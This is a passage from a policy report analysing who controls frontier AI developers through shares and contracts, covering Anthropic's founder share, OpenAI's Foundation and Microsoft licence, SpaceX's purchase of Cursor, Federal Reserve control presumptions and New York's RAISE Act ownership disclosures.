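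The founders' share and the trust's share can also end separately. If only the founders' share lapses, Class A holders take over the general vote and the employees' shares expire too, but the trust keeps its right to appoint directors. KSL reports that the board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. If the trust's share ends, directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions, but nobody outside the ordinary shareholder vote would choose a majority of them.

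#### Amazon, Google and the move to a public company

Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic but very little formal power over its board. According to the final prospectus, Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google holds 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares sold by the underwriters. Both hold Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies also bought Class N shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing.

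These stakes could gain voting rights if sold, because Class N shares generally become Class A when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer. Someone who bought all of Amazon's stake would get at least 7% of the general vote, by a rough calculation from the published percentages. The founders could still outvote the buyer, but a large voting shareholder would have replaced a non-voting one at Anthropic.

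Rijo's summary of the October exhibits also mentions a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, which appears to conflict with the 14.6% figure. The cap may use a different measure or apply only to some of Amazon's shares. A company filing a notice should state which shares it counted and on what date.

The preparations for the listing may have changed control more than the listing itself. Anthropic's first draft prospectus had no founder share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), and a later draft added it. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and a group of preferred investors elected one. The founders now have a majority of the vote for all three seats. A charter change increased the founders' power and ended the investors' right to elect their own director, without requiring any founder to buy anyone out.

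Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's governance rules. Investors can't tell from this label who has control. KSL attributes the status to the trust's power over the board, while Legal 500 connects it to the founders' share.

### OpenAI, its Foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI has a simpler chain of appointments. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group. When OpenAI announced this structure in October 2025, the Foundation had about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%. Later share sales will have changed both figures. But the Foundation's power over the board comes from special shares, so a fall in its percentage wouldn't by itself reduce that power.

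The separation between the Foundation and the company is thin, because nearly all the same people sat on both boards at the start. Delaware's Attorney General obtained some protection against this. Her published terms required the Foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board within a year, including the chair of the safety committee. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors see. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

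California's Attorney General said his agreement would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and keep OpenAI in California. OpenAI's duty to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes is clearer, but the published statement doesn't define "significant" or specify how many days' notice is required, so OpenAI must first judge for itself what to report. Removing the Foundation's right to appoint directors would plainly count as significant, but a new licence for the weights might not, even if it gave another company more practical power over the models.

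That gap matters because of Microsoft's licence. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods end sooner, but its announcement excluded model weights from that category, so its rights to the weights also last until 2032. In April 2026 the companies made the licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained more freedom to sell through other clouds.

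In terms of the five powers, Microsoft has a long-lasting right to use the models, and OpenAI decides who else may have them. If Microsoft holds its own copies, OpenAI can't end that use by switching off an interface. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft had the rights and the capability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. The terms have changed since then, but a shareholder register would not have shown this power.

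The terms of OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general could also change. One expert told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked to modify the agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. That is one person's guess, but a notice rule that relies on those terms should treat any amendment to them as an event to report.

### A new owner and the same controller

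A developer's ownership can change without changing who controls access to its models. When SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, xAI's investors became SpaceX shareholders. But Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so he kept the power to decide who used Grok.

SpaceX then sold $75 billion of shares to the public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Thousands of new investors acquired an indirect interest in Grok, but Musk kept his majority of the votes. So Grok's ownership changed twice in five months without a change in control.

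A regulator might still want a short notice of the February purchase, because it would need to know which company now has the safety duties and whose debts the model could help to secure. But it shouldn't treat the purchase as evidence that control over Grok had passed to someone else.

### When the developer changes who has access

A developer can change who may use a model without selling shares or transferring any rights. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. They included Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic carry no general vote. The organisations Anthropic chose gained a capability that their competitors lacked.

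In September, OpenAI set different levels of access to GPT-6 Astra for different users. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), described plans to release the model first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also plans to widen access and loosen those safeguards for some users through a programme called Daybreak.

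Astra therefore has two important access lists, one for who may use the model and one for who may use it with fewer safeguards. OpenAI can expand the first without changing the second, as it did when it opened Astra to subscribers. News coverage of a "general release" could give the impression that everyone had the same model, when the most dangerous uses were still open only to a few.

Restricting access like this may prevent attacks by giving defenders a head start. But the same decision gives the developer a lot of discretion over its customers and rivals. It can also withdraw ordinary access, as OpenAI said it intended to do to the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it. An outsider who wants to know where control lies would need to ask:

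- How many people can add someone to either list, and can one of them do it alone?
- Does any outside organisation have a capability that nobody else outside the developer has?
- Can users pass their access on to contractors or subsidiaries?
- Who can remove a user, and how quickly?

These questions should also cover the developer's own staff. An executive who gets an exemption from the safeguards has gained one of the five powers, and this case worries Forethought most.

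### Control of a distribution channel

Most people depend on a website to find and download models with published weights. The biggest such site is Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported.

The purchase doesn't give Nvidia control over every model on the site. Developers keep whatever rights they had, and Nvidia can't recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. If it removed a popular model, people would probably post it elsewhere within hours, so the purchase hardly changes who controls a widely copied model.

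Control over the channel does change. Whoever runs the site can take down a model, change the upload terms, or decide which models appear first in a search. Nvidia sells the chips that run many of these models and publishes models of its own, so it has some reason to favour software that works best on its hardware. It also has a strong reason to keep its promise, because a large supply of free models helps it sell chips.

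The more sensitive material on Hugging Face is in private storage, where customers can keep models that only chosen people can download. After the purchase, a company that had stored unreleased weights there while Hugging Face was independent would have a storage provider ultimately owned by a chipmaker, which might also be a competitor. The company's contract and list of users could stay the same. Customers would want to know about the change in ownership before the purchase closed, while they could still move their weights and ask for proof that no copy remained.

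## Comparing control through shares with control through contracts

Equity-based control comes from shares, voting rights or the right to appoint directors, while contractual control comes from agreements such as leases, cloud agreements, licences and loans. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face changes who owns the site but leaves its customers' storage contracts in place. The Colossus lease gave Anthropic the use of a huge cluster without buying any part of the company that owns it. A notice rule has to deal with both kinds of control.

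The table compares typical cases, and its row on insolvency follows American law.

| | Shares | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every decision the company makes, if the holder has enough votes | Only what the contract covers, such as certain chips or one model |
| Duration | Until the holder sells, or new voting shares outnumber its own | Until the term ends, or earlier if a party may give notice |
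| Speed of withdrawal | Usually weeks or months, because the holder must first replace directors or managers | Minutes in practice if the supplier runs the machines, though the contract may require months of notice |
| Visibility to outsiders | Good for large stakes in listed companies, poor for private ones | Poor, unless a party describes the contract to investors |
| Insolvency | Creditors come first and often end up owning the company | The bankrupt company can usually choose to keep the contract or abandon it |
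| Sale of the other side | The buyer gets the votes and the old holder gets paid | The contract usually continues, unless a clause lets the other party end it |

Insolvency can shift control in ways that are hard to predict from a share register or a contract. Suppose Birch, the developer that rents Alder's data centre, goes bankrupt. Its shareholders will probably lose everything, and its creditors may swap their debts for new shares and choose the next board. Alder generally can't cancel the lease just because Birch has filed for bankruptcy. Birch can keep the lease if it makes up its missed payments and shows that it can pay in future, and it may be able to transfer the lease to another developer.

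If Alder goes bankrupt instead, it can abandon the lease, which would be much worse for Birch. American law lets the tenant of a building stay on, but doesn't extend that protection to leased equipment, so Birch might lose the chips even while it keeps the right to occupy the halls.

If a buyer buys Birch's shares, Birch is still the same legal company and its lease normally carries on. If the buyer buys only Birch's assets, Birch has to transfer the lease, which many contracts forbid without the landlord's consent. A change-of-control clause covers a share sale by giving Alder rights, often the right to end the lease, when Birch gets a new owner.

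### Why track shares

Shares give their holders power over decisions that no contract mentions. Whoever elects most of a developer's directors can have them replace the chief executive, cancel a lease, retrain a model or publish its weights. In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on the similar point that no contract can cover every eventuality, so it matters a great deal who decides what it leaves open.

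Shares are also easier to count than contractual rights. A company has to know who its shareholders are to hold votes and pay dividends, so it can say who has 10% of the votes without asking a lawyer to interpret a contract. Large voting stakes don't often change hands, and their sale leaves paperwork, whereas the parties to a contract can amend it quickly and privately. Shares are therefore the better basis for a short form that companies fill in consistently and a small office can check.

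These advantages are smaller at a developer with an unusual charter. At Anthropic, where a single share carries most of the general vote, a regulator learns little from counting shares unless it also reads the charter and the founders' agreement, which are rather like contracts.

### Why track contracts

The company that runs Birch's machines can stop a training run immediately, a power that an investor with a fifth of Birch's votes doesn't have. Contracts also determine who will have access to compute. Most outside influence on Anthropic comes through contracts, and its suppliers provide nearly everything it runs on. A register of voting shares would have shown no new supplier in 2026, when Anthropic made hundreds of billions of dollars of compute commitments.

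A supplier can influence a customer that depends on it, even if it owns no shares in the customer and never uses its right to terminate. SpaceX has this kind of influence over Anthropic. A supplier in its position might ask for early access to a model or a promise not to compete in some market, and neither request would appear in the lease.

Dependence is often mutual, though. SpaceX, for example, relies on Anthropic's rent. Contracts also far outnumber large shareholdings, and most of the contracts matter very little. A rule that tracked contracts would have to focus on a few terms, such as rights to terminate or suspend service, exclusivity, vetoes, and the right to pass capacity to someone else.

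If a rule could track only one kind of control, it should probably track contracts for clusters and shares for developers. The tenant usually has the right to decide what a cluster does, whoever owns the building. But a developer's most important choices, such as whether to release a model, mostly belong to its board. Existing law doesn't force a choice between shares and contracts, because regulators in other fields have counted them together for decades.

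### Legal tests that count both

EU merger law defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company through shares, contracts or any other means, whether or not the holder uses that influence. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025), which represents businesses, recommends that all countries require merger filings only when such control changes. It counts influence over the choice of chief executive, business operations, annual budgets or strategic investments as control. Its members would benefit from filing less often, but even the test it prefers covers influence that exists only in practice.

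A contract alone can confer decisive influence, but this is rare. Under the European Commission's 2008 guidance, the contract must give control over management and resources similar to what a buyer would get, and it must last a very long time. A lease that either side can end on 90 days' notice would almost certainly not qualify.

A supply deal is more likely to count as control when it is combined with a shareholding. Under the European Commission's 1998 guidance, reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, economic dependence can exceptionally amount to control. This can happen when a very important long-term supply agreement, or credit from a supplier or customer, is "coupled with structural links". A shareholding is the obvious such link. The 2008 notice, listed in the Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines* as the replacement for the 1998 texts, keeps this example.

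British law sets a lower threshold. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy. Under its guidance, a stake of more than 25% of the votes is likely to be enough, because the holder can usually block special resolutions. The CMA may also examine stakes of 15% or more, and occasionally smaller ones. It considers board seats and supply or finance agreements as well.

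De facto control and a controlling interest are the levels above material influence. A company has de facto control when it decides the other company's policy in practice, and a controlling interest normally means it holds over half the votes. Moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger, but an increase within a level does not, however large.

#### The Federal Reserve's tiers

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has quantified the trade-off between shares and contracts. It supervises companies that control banks, partly to keep commercial businesses from running banks. Since 1956, federal law has set the threshold for control at 25% of the votes. Congress added a test of "controlling influence" in 1970 because investors could hold just under 25% and still direct a bank.

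The Fed then judged such cases one by one for fifty years, which left investors unsure how it would rule. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) removed much of that uncertainty by setting out presumptions of control. Under these presumptions, the larger an investor's voting stake, the less business it may do with the company before it is presumed to control it. The figures below come from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021).

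| Investor's share of any class of votes | The Fed presumes control if their dealings reach this share of the company's annual revenue or expenses | Examples of other grounds for the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | No limit on dealings | A contract to manage the company |
| 5% to under 10% | 10% | A quarter of the board, or a contractual right that significantly limits the company's choices |
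| 10% to under 15% | 5% | Dealings that are not on market terms |
| 15% to under 25% | 2% | The investor's representative chairs the board |
| 25% or more | Any amount, since the law treats this stake as control | None needed |

Grounds for presuming control at a smaller stake also apply at a larger one. The Fed also presumes control when an investor holds a third or more of a company's total equity, even if the investor has few or no votes.

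The Fed uses a sliding scale because business ties give an investor both a way to influence a company and a reason to do so. A bank that gets a tenth of its revenue from one shareholder has good reason to listen to that shareholder, who in turn has more to gain from influencing the bank. Many commenters on the draft called the limits too low, and some argued that influence over a business relationship differs from influence over a company's management. The Fed kept the limits but made what the law firm Covington (2020) calls the only change to these presumptions. The draft would have measured the dealings as a share of either side's revenue or expenses, but the final rule counts only those of the company receiving the investment.

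The Fed's rule covers banks, and nobody applies it to AI developers, but an analogy shows how its tiers would work for them. Suppose that Elm, a cloud company, sells computing to Birch, an AI developer with expenses of $15 billion a year, and also wants to invest in Birch.

| Elm's share of Birch's votes | Elm's annual sales to Birch | Share of Birch's expenses | Would Elm be presumed to control Birch? |
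|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.2 billion | 8% | No |
| 6% | $1.2 billion | 8% | No, because the limit is 10% |
| 6% | $1.8 billion | 12% | Yes |
| 11% | $1.2 billion | 8% | Yes, because the limit is now 5% |
| 16% | $0.6 billion | 4% | Yes, because the limit is now 2% |
| 25% | None | 0% | Elm has control by law |

Elm crosses the threshold either by selling Birch more computing while its stake stays at 6%, or by raising its stake from 6% to 11% while the cloud contract stays the same. To stay below the threshold with an 11% stake, it would have to cut its sales to under $750 million. With a 16% stake, it would have to cut them to under $300 million.

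Elm could also cross the threshold without doing anything. If Birch cut other spending and its total expenses fell to $11.5 billion, the original $1.2 billion contract would rise from 8% to just over 10% of the total, and a 6% stake would be enough for the presumption. A notice rule like this would need a fixed date each year for calculating the percentage, or companies would have to recalculate it constantly.

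Contract terms can matter more than the amount of money. If Elm held 6% and had a veto over Birch's new lines of business, the Fed would presume control even if Elm sold Birch no computing. The copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile lists a ban on new lines of business among its examples of a "limiting contractual right". Rights to notice of important events and to regular consultation don't count. That seems a sensible line for AI too, although a supplier may gain a lot from learning a rival's technical plans through consultation.

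The presumption can be rebutted. A company that receives a preliminary finding of control has 30 days to offer a plan for ending the relationship, apply for approval, or contest the finding and ask for a hearing.

Copying the Fed's tiers would miss the companies that matter most in AI. The tiers start at 5% of the votes, so a supplier with no shares could provide all of a developer's computing without reaching the lowest one. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry no general vote and are well short of a third of its equity. The Fed treats some convertible shares as if the holder had already converted them, which might bring those stakes in, but it would be odd for a rule about reliance on suppliers to depend on how convertible shares are counted. An AI version would need a tier for large suppliers with no votes.

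A disclosure rule could also set lower thresholds than the Fed does, because crossing them would have lighter consequences. Some commenters pointed out that the Change in Bank Control Act requires an investor to file a single notice, whereas control under the Bank Holding Company Act brings permanent supervision, examinations and restrictions on a company's other business. If an AI company only has to file a form, a mistaken presumption of control would do it much less harm.

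### How authorities judged the AI partnerships

Competition authorities have applied tests like these to the largest AI partnerships, mostly without finding a merger. The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 and decided in March 2025 that it had no merger to review. It considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control. The deadline for reviewing the 2019 change had passed years earlier.

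In January 2025, while the CMA's inquiry was still open, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal instead. This contract change reduced Microsoft's influence even though it sold no shares, and the CMA cited OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft as one reason for its decision.

Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a British campaign group, said the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then found nothing wrong within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming its chair. The timing does look awkward, but the CMA's reasoning is consistent with the law it had to apply, and it warned against reading the decision as a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns. Microsoft said the partnership promoted competition and innovation. The stronger criticism is of the law itself, because six years of growing ties between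 two companies did not matter unless they raised one company's control over the other from one level to the next. The European Commission had similarly concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

The CMA ended its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. It had no power to go further because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the companies' share of supply was too small. Sales in one country are a poor guide to a young AI developer's importance, because it may train a frontier model long before it earns much there.

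In November 2024 the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic through their partnership. Google's shares carried no votes, and Anthropic could buy computing from other companies and sell its models through other clouds. The finding was reasonable at the time. Anthropic has since planned to spend $111 billion with Google, but the decision does not require either company to report that the relationship has grown.

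The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the contracts between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares, rights to part of the developers' revenue, and various rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

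FTC staff thought these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, restrict other companies' access to computing and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and financial information. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, warned that rushing to regulate AI could stifle it.

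The FTC got the contracts because it has the power to demand them. The CMA also had access to confidential documents, but it had to decide whether a merger had taken place, so most of what it learned about dependence could not affect the result. Vaithyanathan is right that merger law misses influence of this kind. Still, the FTC took a year to describe three partnerships, and the terms of two of them have changed substantially since. A register with a few standard questions about exclusivity, vetoes and spending commitments would be far less thorough but much easier to keep up to date.

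### Cursor gets a new owner

SpaceX's purchase of the coding tool Cursor shows how control through shares and control through contracts affected each other over eight months. Cursor belonged to a start-up called Anysphere and let its users choose between models from several developers, including OpenAI.

SpaceX was an important supplier to Cursor before it agreed to buy the company. Cursor began leasing computing power from SpaceX's AI unit in April 2026, according to Kay in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork*. That month the companies also agreed terms for a possible takeover. If SpaceX decided against paying the full price, it could instead pay $10 billion and keep any improvements the partnership had made to its Grok models, Tech Brew (2026) reported. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, Cursor's maker, for $60 billion in stock, Fortune (2026) reported.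 By then the two companies had been training a model together for months, and they released it as Grok 4.5 in July.

The purchase closed on 14 August. A rule that tracked only shares would date the change in control to that day, or perhaps to the June agreement. By then, Cursor had spent about four months using its future owner's chips, and some of the partnership's value had already gone into Grok.

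OpenAI published *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) on 28 August, two weeks after the acquisition closed. OpenAI said that its contract with Cursor gave it "a limited time window" to cancel after a change of control. It proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. It would not supply future models, including Astra, in the meantime.

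The clause let OpenAI withdraw access because of a sale of shares. Without it, OpenAI might have had to wait for the contract to expire or prove that Cursor had broken it. But OpenAI had to act within the window. A $60 billion purchase by a listed company was hard to miss, whereas a supplier might not hear about a quiet sale of a private company until its right to cancel had expired. Requiring companies to tell suppliers before a sale closes would solve this problem more reliably than requiring a report to a regulator weeks afterwards.

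OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both businesses now belong to SpaceX. The analyst firm IDC (2026) saw a competitive advantage in the decision, because OpenAI was removing its models from a leading alternative to its own coding tool, Codex. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. A notice could record which clause a company used and when, but it would be a poor way to find out the company's reasons.

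The planned cutoff would also have been partial, because programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by opening their own accounts with OpenAI and paying its standard prices. Their access would then have come under their own contracts instead of Cursor's, and OpenAI could have dealt with each of them directly.

European law gave Cursor's users little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that EU rules let customers leave a cloud provider on two months' notice but don't protect customers whose provider ends the service. It's also unclear whether those rules cover access to AI models. The only notice the users could count on came from a contract they had never seen, between two other companies.

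OpenAI did not cut off access. On 12 November it postponed the deadline without setting a new one, according to the French site Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, after SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on how SpaceX and its users could use the models and their outputs, but did not describe those protections. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

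OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may want the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI. The right to cancel seems to have been useful in bargaining. OpenAI kept a large customer and obtained terms it preferred, while SpaceX kept a popular feature of a product it had just bought for $60 billion.

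The table sets out what two simple notice rules would have caught.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Rule on shares only | Rule on contracts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Cursor leases SpaceX's computing | No notice | Notice, if the lease is large enough |
| 14 August | SpaceX completes the purchase | Notice | No notice |
| 28 August | OpenAI gives notice of cancellation | No notice | Notice |
| 12 November | OpenAI extends access | No notice | Notice, if the rule covers extensions |
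| 2 December | New agreement adds Astra | No notice | Notice |

Someone who read only the first list would know that Cursor had a new owner but not that it might lose OpenAI's models. The second list would show OpenAI dropping a customer for no apparent reason. The 28 August filing would also have become wrong on 12 November, so companies would have to correct a notice when a planned event didn't happen.

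Based on what the companies have published, SpaceX never gained the power to copy or retrain OpenAI's models, so OpenAI kept control of them throughout. But OpenAI now supplies them to SpaceX, a competitor that owns a tool through which many programmers use OpenAI's best models. SpaceX can decide how prominently to offer those models beside Grok, subject to whatever the new contract requires.

### Anthropic's test for customers' owners

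In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in places where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate. The ban includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Anthropic was concerned that foreign governments could compel such companies to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that some had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries.

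OpenAI's clause with Cursor could apply to any new owner and gave OpenAI a limited time to decide what to do. Anthropic's rule covers only some owners, but it applies for as long as someone is a customer. Under that rule, eligibility depends on who owns a customer's shares, and the contract lets Anthropic withdraw access. A company can therefore lose its eligibility when another company buys it, even if its staff, offices and use of Claude stay the same.

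Indirect ownership makes the 50% threshold harder to apply. Suppose a company in an unsupported country owns 70% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a British customer. Multiplying the stakes gives 42%, which is below the threshold. But the parent still controls the customer, because it can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the customer's. Anthropic's broader wording about control should cover this case. A rule that gave only the percentage would need to specify whether to multiply stakes or check for a majority at each step.

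The rule also depends on Anthropic finding out that a customer has been sold. The customer has little incentive to report a sale that will end its access, and Anthropic can't easily see who owns a private company, especially if the customer buys Claude through another company's cloud. If the customer lied about its ownership, Anthropic might be able to close the account once it learned the truth, but by then the new owner could have been using the model for months.

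## What AI laws require developers to report about ownership

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest AI developers to file a statement naming their main owners and to renew it when ownership of a frontier model changes. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law.

The statements go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that the deputy director for the Act was DIGIT's first full-time employee, although other department staff were already working on the law.

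### Section 1428 clause by clause

The table paraphrases the six subdivisions in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

| Subdivision | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs |
| 2 | The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially; the office sets the form and may ask for more |
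| 3 | The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, owners and three contacts |
| 4 | Large frontier developers pay for the office between them |
| 5 | After a hearing, the office may charge $1,000 for each day without a required filing or correction, plus unpaid assessments |
| 6 | The office publishes a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details |

Subdivision 3 requires a private developer to list everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more and need not list former owners.

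The five-year history is a good idea. Suppose Cedar, an investor, owned 20% of Birch until last spring, when it sold its stake to an unknown fund. A list of current owners would show only the fund. Birch's statement would also show Cedar, so DIGIT could ask Cedar about the buyer.

But the law requires developers to report owners' names, not the percentages they hold. If Cedar had instead raised its stake from 6% to 60% by buying out dozens of small shareholders, it would have taken over Birch without changing the list of reported names. Birch could argue that nothing it had reported had changed.

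Splitting a stake between friendly investors is a harder way to avoid reporting, because the full Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. Two investors who each hold 3% and coordinate their votes could therefore count as one owner of 6%.

The two rules conflict when a listed company owns a private developer. Suppose Elm is listed and owns all of Birch. Birch is privately held, which suggests the 5% rule applies, but its ultimate parent is publicly traded, which suggests the 50% rule does. The legislature probably meant the 50% rule to prevail, since most subsidiaries of listed companies are private and the reference to a public parent would otherwise have very little effect. Birch would then have to name only Elm. Under the 5% rule, it might also have to name Elm's larger shareholders.

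It isn't clear how much of this will be public. DIGIT must publish which developers have filed and must not publish their contacts, but the Act neither requires nor forbids publishing who owns them. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-risk assessments from the state's freedom of information law but doesn't mention disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request a disclosure statement, though the developer might object on other grounds, such as trade secrets.

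Failing to file could also cost much more than $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the Attorney General can sue large developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She can sue over a failure to transmit a document that the Act requires, which seems to include a disclosure statement.

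### When a renewal is due

Section 1428 does not specify how many days a developer has to renew a statement after a transfer, though the Act sets specific time limits for other duties. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework. According to National Law Review, guidance from the Department of Financial Services requires summaries of internal risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

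The law sets no deadline for renewing the statement after a transfer, but waiting would be risky. The law forbids a developer to operate a frontier model without a current statement, and a statement it should already have renewed is arguably not current. On this strict reading, renewal is due on the day of the transfer. A company planning a sale should ask DIGIT beforehand whether it allows any extra time.

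The contents of the renewed statement are a bigger problem, because none of the items in subdivision 3 concerns the model. Suppose Birch sells its best model to another company, Fir, and keeps its own shareholders, offices and contacts. Birch has to renew its statement, but under the statute alone it could submit the same information with a new date. DIGIT would not learn which model Birch had sold or who had bought it.

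Fir might not have to file, since buying finished weights doesn't seem to make it a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* takes the same view of companies that only use, license, host or deploy other developers' models. The penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without a filing applies to "any person", but only where section 1428 required the filing, and Fir would argue that it didn't. The Act also doesn't define a large frontier model.

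A buyer's position would be less clear if it retrained the model. The Act counts the original training and later fine-tuning together when it measures a model's size, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. A buyer whose retraining took 1% of that amount would have a good argument that the law still did not cover it.

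Suppose Fir buys Birch's shares instead of the model. Birch still owns the model, so the trigger for a transfer of ownership doesn't apply. Adding Fir to the list of owners would normally be a material change, so Birch would have to renew, at least while it was private.

By contrast, if Birch moved the model into a wholly owned subsidiary to save tax, the model would have a new legal owner and Birch would have to renew, even though the same people still ran everything. The trigger that sounds most like a change-of-control rule may therefore produce more filings about reorganisations than about real changes in control.

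### When a private developer lists its shares

The threshold for naming an owner rises from 5% to 50% when a developer goes public. The next table applies both thresholds to hypothetical owners, assuming that Birch sells so few new shares that their stakes hardly change.

| Owner | Stake in Birch | On the list while Birch is private? | On the list once Birch is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, the founder | 40% | Yes | No |
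| Elm, its cloud supplier | 22% | Yes | No |
| Cedar, an investor | 9% | Yes | No |
| Oak, an investor | 3% | No | No |
| Hazel, who sold out last year | Formerly 8% | Yes, as a former owner | No |

Birch's list goes from four names to none, although the same people still run the company. Elm could then more than double its stake, to 49%, and still not appear on the list. Under American banking law, a 25% stake would count as control.

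The legislature may have chosen 50% because large shareholders of listed companies already report their stakes under securities law. Avoiding duplicate reporting would be sensible, but the state could have asked companies to attach copies of those filings. Instead, someone at DIGIT has to know that the filings exist and find them.

The wording may weaken the list further. A private developer names its owners at the time it files the statement, while a public one names those it has "at the time of registration". If that means only the first registration, a public company could argue that it need not list a buyer who later acquired 60% of it. The duty to renew after a material change suggests otherwise, but DIGIT should rule out this reading.

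Anthropic went public six weeks before the law takes effect, so it doesn't have to name Amazon or Google, whose stakes are both well above 5%. If it had stayed private, it would have had to name both in its first statement.

OpenAI is still private, so it should have to name Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, assuming both own more than 5% after later share sales. The statute doesn't require it to mention the Foundation's power over the board or Microsoft's licence to the models.

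### Whether votes count as an "interest"

Founder LLC's single share in Anthropic carries 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. The Act doesn't define "interest" or "beneficially own". If the share counts as a "fifty percent or greater interest", Founder LLC will probably be the only owner on Anthropic's list. If it doesn't, the list may be empty.

There is a decent argument for counting voting power as ownership. In American securities law, a person can be a beneficial owner of a share because they have the power to vote it, even if someone else gets the dividends. The list is also presumably meant to show New York who is behind a developer, and it would be of little use for that if it left out the holder of most of the votes.

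On the other hand, the Act defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, so the legislature could have asked who controls a developer, but it asked who owns an interest in it. It would be a stretch to say that someone owns half of Anthropic if they would receive nothing for the founder share when the company was sold. The 50.1% is also enough to elect only three of the seven directors.

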